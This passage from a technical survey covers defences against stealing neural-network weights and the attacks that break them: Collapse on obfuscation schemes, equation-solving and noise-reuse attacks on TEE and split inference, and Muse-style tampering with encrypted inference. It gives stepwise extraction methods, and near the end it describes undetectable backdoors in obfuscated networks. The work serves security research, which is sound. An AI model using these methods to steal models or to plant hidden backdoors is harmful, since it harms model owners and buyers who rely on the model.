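The attacker could still work out the number of masks and undo the shuffling, but lost more of the private weights as the number of masks grew, because the masks covered more of the 768 dimensions. With 512 masks, the surrogate agreed with the victim about half the time, which is chance level for a task with two answers. At that point, the TEE was doing as much arithmetic as it would have done without the GPU. This comparison counts operations, and running times would depend on the hardware.

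### Collapse: one attack on a family of schemes

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that ArrowCloak's weakness is widespread. They found that seven published schemes use only four operations: changing a few scattered weights, adding a small number of shared masks, scaling vectors and shuffling them. However a designer combines these, the result has the form

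(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

Here *W* is the private weight matrix, *S* contains the scattered changes, *L* the shared masks, *D* the scales and Π the shuffle. None of the four operations mixes the private vectors together enough to hide their directions. Scaling and shuffling don't change the directions, scattered changes change them only slightly, and shared masks affect only a few dimensions.

The Collapse attack exploits the fact that several schemes regularly change the disguise. The attacker records the exposed weights after each change. To work out how the shuffles differ between two recordings, the attacker takes 32 vectors from each and counts the dimensions they span together. If both sets come from the same 32 private vectors and each recording has two masks, the 64 vectors span only 36 dimensions, with 32 from the private vectors and four from the masks. If one private vector differs,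 they span 37. By swapping vectors in and out, the attacker can line up the two recordings completely.

With four aligned recordings, the attacker can separate the changing masks from the fixed private vectors. The attacker then matches the result to the public model and trains it briefly on labelled data equal to at most 1% of the original training set. Changing the disguise more often gives the attacker more recordings to compare, which can make a model easier to steal.

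Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the surrogates' average accuracy.

| Scheme | Disguise | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Scattered changes | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Shared masks | 90.63% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffling | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | Shared mask, scaling and shuffling | 90.33% |
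| All four operations combined | | 89.97% |
| No protection | | 91.11% |
| Whole model hidden | | 62.51% |

Each result comes from a single run, but the gap between about 90% and 62.51% is too large for chance to explain.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a defence outside the family. It replaces each vector with a mixture of two vectors and mixes the rows of the weight matrix in a similar way. It takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak, and it cut Collapse's average accuracy to 62.23%. But they didn't adapt Collapse to the new mixing, and they explicitly don't claim that the defence would withstand an attack designed for it.

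### Misreading a black-box score

Designers of these schemes compare two surrogate models, one built by attacking the disguised model and one built using only the victim's answers. If the two are equally accurate, the exposed weights gave that attacker no measurable help, but they might still help an attacker who uses a different method. ArrowCloak had looked safe by this test when the attack was ArrowMatch.

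Another example is *LoRO*, in which Xiong, Sun and colleagues proposed hiding every weight under masks built from a few shared factors. They reported that surrogates made against it were 0.94 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier schemes. LoRO took 1.49 times as long as an unprotected model, while running everything in the TEE took 112 times as long. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Collapse raised the accuracy of surrogates of LoRO-protected models to 1.45 times the black-box baseline, close to the 1.46 times for an unprotected model.

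An attacker can always score 1 by ignoring the disguised weights, starting from the public model and training on the answers. A score below 1 should therefore have been a warning about the attack, because it means that using the disguised weights made the attack worse. The defence proposed by Zhou and colleagues has the same problem on their image classifier, where Collapse reached 53.40% and the black-box attack 68.44%. That result shows that Collapse is the wrong attack to use there, but it is weak evidence of how well the defence would resist a better one.

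### Amulet

According to *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues), designers must choose between schemes with security guarantees, which are slow because they use the TEE so often, and fast schemes, which are insecure. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) claims to offer both speed and a proof of security. It uses the TEE only twice per query, to disguise the input and restore the output.

ArrowCloak replaces a layer's weight matrix *W* with *Q*⁻¹*WS*, where *Q* and *S* are secret random matrices. Each layer's disguise cancels part of the previous layer's, so the TEE isn't needed between layers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, first 3 and then 5. The GPU stores the first as 3 × 2 = 6 and the second as 5 ÷ 2 × 7 = 17.5. An input of 1 becomes 6 and then 105, and the TEE divides by 7 to get the correct answer, 15.

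ReLU needs extra steps because it treats positive and negative numbers differently, and a random mixture would scramble the two. Amulet temporarily switches to a disguise that only shuffles numbers and multiplies them by positive amounts, because ReLU leaves this kind of disguise intact. In tests on a laptop, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the GPU, and was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE. The extra steps use a lot of storage, increasing the largest image classifier from 223 to 677 megabytes.

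Amulet falls outside the family of schemes that Collapse breaks. It mixes all the private vectors into each exposed vector and also mixes that vector's entries, so the exposed vectors preserve no private direction for an attacker to match. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested Amulet.

Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the exposed weights contain no information about the private ones, even if the user can send any inputs they like. The proof relies on the fact that every possible private matrix could have produced any given exposed matrix with some choice of *Q* and *S*. But the exposed matrix must also leave each private matrix exactly as likely as it was before, and Amulet doesn't achieve this by drawing the entries of its secret matrices from between −1 and 1. For example, a single private weight might be equally likely to be 1 or 1,000 before the user sees the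 disguised weight. If the disguised weight is larger than 500, the private one is 750 times more likely to be 1,000 than 1.

The proof also treats each layer separately, although neighbouring layers share secrets. In a language model's attention blocks, the design requires the same mask *N* at the input and output. The GPU stores one weight matrix as *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S* and another as *S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*. A user who multiplies them cancels *S* and gets *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*W*ₒ*N*, which has the same eigenvalues (a set of numbers characteristic of a matrix) as the private product *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ. If the matrices were single numbers, *N* would cancel too, and the user would learn the product of the two private weights.

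These leaks contradict the claim of zero information, but they don't reveal the weights themselves, and it is unknown whether they would help a thief. Mao and colleagues didn't try to steal a protected model. Their experimental evidence for secrecy is that the disguised weights have a different statistical distribution from the originals.

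## SLIP: splitting a model between its owner and the user

In Microsoft's SLIP, the user's device never receives the most important part of the weights, even in disguised form. The owner keeps that part on a trusted machine, such as a cloud server or a TEE, which works with the device on every query. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) proposed the design for language models, and Jain and colleagues later supplied formal definitions and proofs. SLIP assumes that the attacker controls the device, can study it indefinitely, and knows the architecture and the protocol.

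Cryptographic program obfuscation could in principle remove the need for a trusted machine, but it is far too slow for a neural network.

### Dividing the weights

SLIP writes a layer's weight matrix *W* as the sum of an owner's share and a device's share. It chooses the shares with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple pieces:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *u* and *v* is a vector of length 1, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how strong each piece is. The owner keeps the first *k* pieces, and the device stores the sum of the rest as an ordinary matrix.

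For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two pieces. The first has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a singular value of 4. The second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and a singular value of 2. With *k* = 1, the owner keeps the first piece and the device gets the second.

The owner's share takes little computation because multiplying by *k* pieces of an *m* × *n* matrix needs about *k*(*m* + *n*) multiplications instead of *mn*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with *k* = 50, the owner does 409,600 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

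### What unmasked messages leak

In the simplest protocol, the owner would send each layer's input to the device, which would multiply it by its share and return the result. The owner would then add the result from its own share, apply an activation function such as ReLU, and send the output back as the next layer's input.

The device has then seen both the input and the output of the layer. Suppose a neuron has two weights, and the device sees it turn the input (1, 2) into 11 and the input (2, 1) into 10. The user can write

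*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 11
2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 10

and solve for the weights, 3 and 4. Subtracting the device's share leaves the owner's. ReLU hides only negative sums, so every positive output gives an exact equation. A neuron with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 independent equations, and each token the model processes can supply one. If half the outputs are positive, about 8,000 tokens of varied text would be enough.

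### Masking the messages

SLIP prevents this by adding a random number, called a mask, to everything the owner sends. All the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. With a prime of 101, an activation (the number entering the layer) of 7 and a device weight of 5, the protocol works as follows:

1. *Prepare the mask.* Before the query, the owner picks 60 at random from the numbers 0 to 100. It calculates 5 × 60 = 300, which wraps around to 98, and stores both numbers.

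2. *Send the masked activation.* The owner sends 7 + 60 = 67.

3. *Multiply.* The device calculates 5 × 67 = 335, which wraps around to 32, and returns it.

4. *Remove the mask.* The owner subtracts 98 from 32 and gets −66, which wraps around to 35. This is the correct product, 5 × 7.

5. *Add the owner's share.* If the owner's weight is 3, it adds 3 × 7 = 21 to get 56, the same as the undivided weight of 8 would give. It then applies ReLU and masks the result with a new random number for the next layer.

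The device learns nothing about the activation from the number 67, because every mask is equally likely. The activation could be 7 with a mask of 60, or 20 with a mask of 47. Amulet's disguise, by contrast, does reveal something about the data it hides.

The prime has to be larger than any true result. With 101, an activation of 30 would give 150, which wraps around to 49, and the owner would get the wrong answer. The model also has to use whole numbers, and rounding to them can lower accuracy, although Refael and colleagues say their protocol doesn't. *SpliTEE* (2026), which uses masks to hide customers' prompts from the company running the model, traces the technique to Tramèr and Boneh. It reports that rounding lowered accuracy by up to 0.5% in their image classifiers and up to 1.9% in a later system for language models.

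### Proof by simulation

To prove that the masked messages are useless to the device, Jain and colleagues use a hypothetical program called a simulator, which has no access to the owner's weights. It receives only the query, the model's final answer and the device's share, and must produce a record of the exchange that nobody can distinguish from a real one.

The simulator can forge a record by writing random numbers wherever the owner would have sent a masked activation. The real messages are also uniformly random, so the forged and real records have the same distribution. Any method for working out the owner's weights from real records would therefore work equally well on forged ones, which the user could make without the owner's messages. So the messages add nothing to what the user could already learn from the device's share and the model's answers.

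The proof holds however much computing power the user has, provided that the masks are truly random and the owner never reuses them. In practice, the owner would probably generate the masks with a cryptographic random number generator, so the guarantee would cover only attackers who can't break the generator. In either case, the user can still learn whatever the model's inputs and outputs reveal.

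The proof assumes that the owner masks the input to every layer after the first. The 2024 design doesn't do this. It splits only selected layers and stores the others whole on the device, and the owner sends unmasked activations whenever the next layer is whole. If a split layer sits between two whole layers, the device calculates the split layer's input and receives its output, so the user can solve the same equations as before.

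Refael and colleagues suggest splitting every layer in a group of neighbouring blocks, the repeating units of a language model. The device then receives only the group's inputs and outputs, which makes the equations much harder to solve. But this is still more information than the simulator has, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Whether the device's share is safe

Even a perfect protocol would not protect the model if the user could rebuild it from the device's share. Jain and colleagues therefore assume that the split is "safe". They say a surrogate ε-approximates the model if its average error is at most 1 + ε times the model's. For a model with an error of 10% and ε = 0.2, the surrogate's error could be up to 12%. A split is safe if, for every efficient attacker who has the device's share and can query the model, another efficient attacker could approximate the model about as well through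 queries alone.

This definition doesn't limit how many more queries the second attacker needs, except that the number must grow only polynomially with the model's size. A split could therefore count as safe even if the device's share greatly reduced the number of queries needed to steal the model.

Nobody has proved that SLIP's split is safe. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every language model has a safe split, and Jain and colleagues call the use of singular values a heuristic. The evidence comes from experiments on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small.

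The first experiment removed the strongest pieces from one layer at a time and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between. For some types of layer, removing fewer than ten pieces raised perplexity from about 10 to thousands. Skipping whole blocks did the most damage near the start of the model, which is one reason to split blocks there.

These results show that the device's share works poorly as it is, but it might still be easy to repair. The researchers therefore also tried to restore Phi-2 by training the exposed part on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They tested five ways of splitting the model and compared them with a model with random weights. The splits that left between 92% and 97.5% of the parameters on the device resisted ten rounds of training.

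That test used a weaker attacker than the definition of safety allows. The attacker trained only on public text, but under the definition it could also query the victim. The attacker also used a general training method that didn't exploit how SLIP divides the weights.

In the 2 × 2 example, the device holds the piece built from (1, −1). The vectors in different pieces are always at right angles, so the hidden piece must be built from (1, 1), and the user only has to find its strength. Refael and colleagues recognised this problem and concluded that the owner must keep at least two pieces.

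But keeping more pieces only partly solves the problem. The user can still work out the space in which all the hidden vectors lie from the device's share. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 50 hidden pieces, this leaves 50 × 50 = 2,500 unknown numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the whole matrix. Rounding the device's share would make this information somewhat less exact. A user could try to find the missing numbers by training only those on the victim's answers, but the experiments didn't test this.

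The split looks even weaker if the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. The device's share is the full matrix minus a few pieces, so it resembles a matrix hidden by a small number of shared masks, and Zhou and colleagues broke schemes that used such masks. They didn't test SLIP, but a user could fill in the missing pieces with the public model's weights, much as Liu and colleagues did when they attacked ArrowCloak. SLIP is therefore more promising for models that a company trained from scratch and never published.

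### How much work the owner keeps

Refael and colleagues estimated that the owner would do only 1.5% of the model's arithmetic. They calculated this for a simplified Llama 2 with 70 of its 224 layers split and 50 pieces hidden in each. For an input of 32 tokens, they estimated that the device would take 150 milliseconds, the network 71 and the owner's server less than one.

The 1.5% figure excludes most of the computation needed to prepare masks. Before using a mask, the owner has to multiply it by the device's share, which is the same multiplication that SLIP is meant to pass to the device. The estimate assumes that the owner avoids this step by building every mask from 50 noise vectors already multiplied by that share. The proof doesn't cover masks made this way.

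Using a fresh mask for every token and split layer raises the owner's total work to about 32% of the arithmetic needed to run the model. The owner can do most of this work in advance, when its computers are idle, but that doesn't reduce the total. Jain and colleagues call a protocol efficient if the owner does at most about a tenth of the work it would take to run the model alone, counting only work done during the query.

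The network estimate is also far too low. It includes a 35-millisecond delay only once, although the owner and the device have to exchange messages for each of the 70 split layers in turn. Even if 35 milliseconds covers a message and its reply, the delays add up to 2.45 seconds. The estimate also understates the amount of data by a factor of ten. The formula gives 18.5 million numbers, or 74 megabytes, which would take another three seconds to send at the assumed 25 megabytes a second. Later tokens need much less data, but the delays would still make each one take at least 2.45 seconds.

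### Catching a device that cheats

The proof by simulation assumes that the device does its multiplications correctly. A user could instead return false results and study how the model's answers change. Jain and colleagues guard against this with Freivalds' check, which tests a matrix multiplication without repeating it.

The owner secretly picks a list of random numbers *z* in advance and multiplies it by the device's share to get a second list, *v*. During the query, the owner multiplies each number in *z* by the matching number in the device's reply and adds up the products, then does the same with *v* and the message it sent to the device. If the device computed its reply correctly, the two totals match.

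In the earlier example, each list has one number. If *z* is 10, then *v* is 10 × 5 = 50. The correct reply, 32, gives 10 × 32 = 320, and the message gives 50 × 67 = 3,350. Both wrap around to 17. If the device had replied 40, the first total would have been 400, which wraps around to 97, so the owner would have stopped the query.

A wrong reply passes with probability 1/*p*, where *p* is the prime. Using *k* independent lists lowers this to 1/*p*ᵏ. Over *L* layers, the chance that the owner accepts a wrong answer is at most *L*/*p*ᵏ, which is roughly one in ten million with one list, 224 layers and a prime of about two billion. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, each check takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

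### What happens when masks aren't fresh

Putting the owner's part in a TEE on the user's device would remove the network delay. But the TEE would then have to prepare the masks itself, and it has little memory and a slow processor.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, published in February 2026, measured this problem on a system modelled on TransLinkGuard. This design shuffles the weights on the GPU, keeps the order secret in the TEE, and masks some of the activations it sends out. When the TEE prepared fresh masks for LLaMA-3 8B, a user with a 128-token prompt waited 187 seconds for the first token.

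A common shortcut reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds. At startup, the TEE stores ten random noise vectors and the result of multiplying each by the weights. It then makes each mask by adding random multiples of these vectors, and combines the stored results in the same way, so it never has to multiply a new mask by the weights.

The masks look random, but they all lie in a ten-dimensional space, while the activations have 14,336 dimensions. A smaller example, with three activations and one noise vector, (1, 2, 3), shows how an attacker can exploit this. The TEE adds a random multiple of the vector to the activations, moves the last number to the front, and sends out the result. The attacker knows neither the vector nor the new order.

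1. *Learn the noise.* The attacker controls everything outside the TEE, so they can give it activations of (0, 0, 0). If the TEE picks a multiple of 5, it sends out (15, 5, 10). The attacker now knows that the noise always has the ratio 3 : 1 : 2.

2. *Send a single 1.* The attacker gives the TEE (1, 0, 0). If the multiple is now 4, the TEE sends out (12, 5, 8). Noise alone would have been (12, 4, 8), so the 1 has moved from first place to second.

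3. *Repeat for the other positions.* This reveals the complete order, and the attacker can put the weights back in place and move on to the next layer.

With ten noise vectors, the attacker needs about ten samples of pure noise, then one query for each activation. The researchers ran the attack on simulations of the protocol, using a single processor thread.

| Model | Queries per layer | Time per layer |
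|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take just over three hours. The attack recovers all the weights exactly and, unlike the attacks on ArrowCloak, doesn't need a public version of the model. The copy of LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

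Storing more noise vectors made the attack take proportionally longer but didn't stop it. Using a random selection of the vectors for each mask didn't stop it either.

The same shortcut defeated a check against cheating in two other systems, Soter and TSQP. Their TEEs add test questions with known answers to the work they send to the GPU, and they build the tests from ten stored vectors. An attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer those correctly and falsify everything else. Freivalds' check avoids this weakness because its random numbers never leave the owner's machine.

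The researchers list SLIP among the designs that use masks in this way, but they didn't attack it. SLIP's proof would rule out their attack if every mask were fresh. However, SLIP's speed estimate uses only 50 noise vectors, which a user could exploit by sending the same prompt 51 times. The activations would be the same each time, so subtracting one masked message from another would leave only noise. Fifty such differences would normally reveal the whole noise space. The user could then remove that space from the messages and see the activations in all but 50 of their 4,096 dimensions.

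The proposed remedy is for a trusted server to send the TEE batches of masks and the products of those masks with the weights, and for the TEE to use each mask only once. *SpliTEE* also keeps a bank of single-use masks. For LLaMA-3 8B, the server would have to send about 2.4 megabytes per token, assuming four bytes per number. The device could no longer work offline for long, and the server would have to do the multiplications that the TEE was too slow to do.

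## Encrypted inference and provable program obfuscation

A hospital may want to use a company's classifier without showing the company its patients' scans, while the company wants to keep the classifier's weights secret. With encrypted inference, the classifier stays on the company's server, which computes on inputs it can't read. With program obfuscation, the hospital would run the classifier on its own computers without learning anything useful from the code.

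Encrypted inference mainly benefits the customer. The owner of an ordinary prediction service already keeps the weights on its own machines, so encryption doesn't make them more secret. It does let the owner serve customers who would otherwise insist on a local copy. The owner can still count queries and charge for them, but can no longer see their contents, so detectors such as PRADA stop working.

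### One layer of an encrypted network

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 and 4 and a bias of 1, and the customer's inputs are 3 and 5. The correct sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 1 = 27. In this small example, encrypted numbers wrap around at 10,000, decrypted numbers wrap around at 100, and the customer's secret key is 123.

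1. *Encrypt the inputs.* For the input 3, the customer picks a random number, 47, and a small error, 1. They calculate 47 × 123 + 100 × 3 + 1 = 6,082 and send the pair (47, 6,082). For the input 5, they pick 82 and an error of −2, and send (82, 584). Real keys contain thousands of numbers, and reading the inputs without the key would mean solving a version of Learning with Errors.

2. *Apply the weights.* The server multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 4, and adds them to get (422, 14,500). It adds 100 for the bias, and the second number wraps around to 4,600.

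3. *Mask the result.* A customer who could decrypt this would learn the neuron's sum, and enough such sums would reveal the weights. The server therefore picks a random mask, 60, and subtracts 100 × 60. It sends back (422, 8,600).

4. *Decrypt.* The customer calculates 422 × 123, which wraps around to 1,906, and subtracts it from 8,600 to get 6,694. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 67.

The customer now holds 67 and the server holds 60. These numbers, called shares, add up to 127, which wraps around to 27, but neither share reveals the sum by itself. A real server also adds fresh randomness before it replies. Otherwise, the customer could get an equation for the weights from the number 422 (47*w*₁ + 82*w*₂ = 422) and another from the small error that they rounded away.

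The ReLU needs a different technique, because homomorphic encryption handles only addition and multiplication. Many systems use secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. For example, the server can prepare a garbled circuit, an encrypted program that the customer can run once without seeing what happens inside. The circuit adds the two shares, applies the ReLU and subtracts a new mask chosen by the server. If the new mask is 12, the customer receives 15. The customer encrypts this number and sends it back, the server adds 12 to the encrypted number, and the next layer begins. After the last layer, the server sends the customer its share of the prediction.

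As with SLIP, a proof by simulation shows that the customer learns only the prediction. The server learns nothing about the input. But both results assume that everyone follows the protocol.

### How a dishonest customer removes the ReLU

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed what happens when the customer doesn't follow the protocol. Suppose a neuron's sum is −20. The ReLU would normally turn this into zero, erasing the information. The customer instead adds 30 to their share of the sum before the ReLU, so the sum becomes 10 and passes through unchanged. They then subtract 30 from their new share, and −20 continues to the next layer. The server can't detect this because it never sees the customer's share unencrypted.

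A customer who does this at every neuron turns the network into a series of linear calculations and can solve for the weights. The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack, by Carlini and colleagues (2020), which used about 30 queries per weight in a network of 100,000 weights. According to *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), the Muse attack needs only one query for every *n* weights when the model returns scores for *n* classes, because each score supplies an equation.

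The customer also recovers the exact weights, which is impossible for someone who sees only a model's answers. The encrypted service was therefore easier to steal from than an ordinary one. The proof was correct for customers who follow the protocol, but dishonest customers could change numbers in the middle of the network, which an ordinary service doesn't allow.

Returning only labels doesn't prevent such attacks. In Chen and Fan's method, the customer finds an input for which two classes are exactly tied, then adds a gradually increasing amount to one hidden neuron's sum. If the sum is −20, the ReLU returns zero until the added amount passes 20, and then the tie breaks. The amount at which it breaks reveals the neuron's sum. For a positive sum, the customer subtracts an amount before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards, and the tie breaks once the sum falls below zero.

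By repeating this, the customer collects the inputs and outputs of each layer and solves for that layer's weights. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, the attack took fewer than 50 queries per weight, with an average error below 0.03%. The attack treats each layer separately, so errors don't build up in deep networks.

### Checking the customer's shares

The Muse repair attaches a tag to each share that the customer uses in a linear layer. The server keeps a secret random number μ, and the tag depends on μ times the share. A customer who changes a share by 30 would have to change the tag by 30μ, which they can't calculate without knowing μ. The server checks the tags and stops if one is wrong.

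The garbled circuit also needs protection, because a customer could enter a different share from the one they received. Lehmkuhl and colleagues designed a step that gives the customer the keys to run the circuit only if the share has a valid tag.

With the repair, the part of the protocol that runs after the customer submits a query took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in the equivalent protocol without it, and used 1.4 times as much communication. But Muse moves most of the extra work into a preparation phase, for which Lehmkuhl and colleagues' conference slides list a 20-fold communication overhead. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) puts Muse's overall computation and communication at about 15 times those of Delphi, the protocol Muse extends.

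Later systems reduced communication and running time. Fang and colleagues report that *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) cut Muse's communication by a factor of more than 28, and that *SIMC 2.0* (2022) then made the linear layers 17.4 times faster. Their own system, CRISP, classified a CIFAR-10 image with a seven-layer network in 22.44 seconds and exchanged 136 megabytes, not counting preparation, compared with 34.51 seconds and 2,244 megabytes for SIMC.

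Fang and colleagues also found that SIMC could leak a model's weights if it reused a garbled circuit for several inputs, as some garbled-circuit implementations do to save time. Reuse could reveal the numbers entering and leaving each ReLU, and the customer could then calculate the weights of the layers in between. In an experiment that assumed this leak, the researchers recovered one layer with a mean squared error below 0.0001. SIMC's proof covers only the basic protocol, so it doesn't rule out a leak introduced by a later optimisation.

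CRISP has a similar gap between its proof and its tests. Its numbers wrap around at a power of two, which makes some cheating easier to hide. For example, a customer could change a share by half the range. If μ is even, the correct tag stays the same, and if μ is odd, it changes by half the range, so the customer has a 50% chance of guessing the correct tag. Fang and colleagues solve this in their proof by using larger numbers for the tags. But they describe all the calculations in their experiments as 32-bit, so the measured times may not include the time this protection adds.

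### Speed in 2026

*Jaguar* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the fastest systems that combine homomorphic encryption with multiparty computation. Most such systems make encrypted numbers wrap around at a prime, which requires a slow calculation after each multiplication. Jaguar uses a power of two, so the computer only has to drop the highest bits. With the image classifier ResNet-50, Jaguar took 32.44 seconds per photograph over a fast local network, compared with 120.82 seconds for an earlier system, Cheetah. Over a slower connection, Jaguar took 51.50 seconds. Each answer required 962 megabytes of communication.

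Jaguar still assumes that customers follow the protocol, so its proof doesn't cover an attack like Muse. Its slowness provides some protection. With special processor instructions, it takes about eight seconds to run ResNet-18, which has around 11 million weights. At 50 queries per weight, a customer sending one query at a time would need about 140 years to copy the network from labels. If the service returned scores for 1,000 classes, however, the Muse attack would need only about 11,000 queries, or roughly a day, assuming it worked as well on this network.

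The server can also run the whole network under fully homomorphic encryption. The customer sends an encrypted input and decrypts the answer, but takes no part in the steps between. The customer holds no shares to tamper with, so the Muse attack doesn't apply. The server has to replace functions such as ReLU with approximations built from addition and multiplication. It also has to refresh the encrypted numbers repeatedly, before their errors grow too large, which takes a lot of computation.

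*NPUFHE* (2026) used this approach to classify a CIFAR-10 image with a 20-layer network in 9.87 seconds on a specialised AI chip. The same task took 810.70 seconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy was 92.21%, compared with 92.41% without encryption.

Language models are slower. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on a 128-token prompt. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) released a complete open-source implementation for the same model and prompt length.

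| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base, one input | Eight H100s | 4.94 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |

The times for Llama cover only processing the prompt. Generating an answer would take more computation for each token. An unprotected model processes a prompt of this length in a fraction of a second.

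Fast encrypted inference doesn't necessarily protect the model's owner. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and aim to protect only the customer's prompt. The weights stay on the server, but the security goal doesn't limit what a customer can learn from the decrypted output. As in the worked example, small errors in that output can depend on the weights unless the server hides them.

Multiparty computation can also run language models. *FuseFSS* (2026) divides the work between two servers. It processed a 128-token input with BERT-large in about 26% less time than the previous leading system of its type, excluding the time both systems need to prepare keys for every answer.

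### Why no obfuscator can hide everything

Homomorphic encryption alone can't give a customer a model that works offline. The owner could send encrypted weights for the customer to compute with, but the answer would also be encrypted, and the customer would need the owner's key to read it. Obfuscation is meant to remove the need for the key by producing a program that gives readable answers but hides how it calculates them. Informal methods only make code harder to understand, while cryptographers want a proof that the calculation stays hidden.

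The strongest definition is virtual black-box obfuscation. It requires that anything an efficient attacker can work out from the obfuscated program, another efficient attacker could work out just by querying the original. Formally, for every efficient attacker *A* there must be an efficient simulator *S* for which

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᴾ = 1]|

is negligibly small. Here *O*(*P*) is the obfuscated version of program *P*, and *S*ᴾ can send queries to *P* but can't see its code. An output of 1 means that the attacker answers "yes" to some question about the program.

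In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses two contrived programs, here called a lock and a tester. The lock contains a random password and a random secret, each 128 bits long. It returns the secret if it receives the password and zero otherwise. The tester contains the same password and secret. It takes another program as input, runs that program on the password, and returns 1 if the result is the secret.

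An attacker who has the obfuscated code of both the lock and the tester can run the tester on the lock. The tester returns 1, because obfuscation doesn't change what the lock does. It would return 0 for a dummy that always returns 0. The attacker can therefore tell a real lock from a dummy in one step, however well the obfuscator disguised the code.

Someone who can only send queries can't do this, because they have no code to give to the tester. To write a program that passes the test, they would need the password and the secret, but there are 2¹²⁸ possible passwords and the lock returns zero for every wrong one. The obfuscated code therefore reveals something that queries don't. Barak and colleagues extended the argument by combining the two programs into one.

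The proof rules out a universal method of virtual black-box obfuscation. Neural networks can implement the programs used in the proof, so no such method can work for all networks either. An ordinary image classifier might still be possible to obfuscate, but a claim of virtual black-box security for one needs a proof specific to that kind of classifier.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Cryptographers therefore turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same answer to every input, no efficient attacker can tell which of the two an obfuscated program came from.

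For example, 2(*x* + 1) and 2*x* + 2 always give the same result, so the obfuscated code mustn't reveal which formula the programmer wrote. Similarly, obfuscation would hide which of several equivalent rescalings of a ReLU network the owner had trained, but that wouldn't matter to a thief. The definition doesn't directly promise to hide anything that all the equivalent programs share, which could include everything that makes the model valuable.

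Indistinguishability obfuscation still hides a model at least as well as any other method that produces a program of the same size. Suppose an equivalent program of that size hides the model well. An attacker who had that program could obfuscate it themselves, and the result would be indistinguishable from the owner's obfuscated program. So the owner's obfuscated program can't reveal more than the equivalent program does. But nobody knows how much the best possible program would hide for a realistic classifier.

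Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the idea to neural networks. They proved that a procedure for obfuscating these networks exists if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for Boolean circuits, which are made of simple operations on bits. The procedure relies on converting networks into circuits and circuits back into networks. Researchers have proposed circuit obfuscators whose security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, but Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

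Obfuscation can hide a backdoor from a model's buyer. Suppose a bank commissions a model that decides on loans, and the supplier obfuscates it to protect its work. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the supplier could include a backdoor that approves any applicant who makes certain small changes to their details. The bank couldn't detect the backdoor even with the complete code and weights.

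Obfuscation is also far too slow, and its output far too large, for practical use. Jain and colleagues cite estimates for the AND of 32 bits, a function that returns 1 only if all 32 are 1. Obfuscating it would take 23.5 minutes, the obfuscated program would occupy 11.6 gigabytes, and each run would take 77 seconds. An ordinary processor computes the same function in about a billionth of a second. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes thousands of simple bit operations, and an image classifier may do billions of multiplications for each picture.

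### What an offline program can't prevent

Even a perfect obfuscator with no overhead would leave two ways to steal the model. A thief could copy the obfuscated file and run it without understanding the code, or train a surrogate on its outputs. If an offline classifier takes a fiftieth of a second per picture, the thief could collect the 60,000 outputs used in the Knockoff Nets attack in 20 minutes, without paying for any of them.

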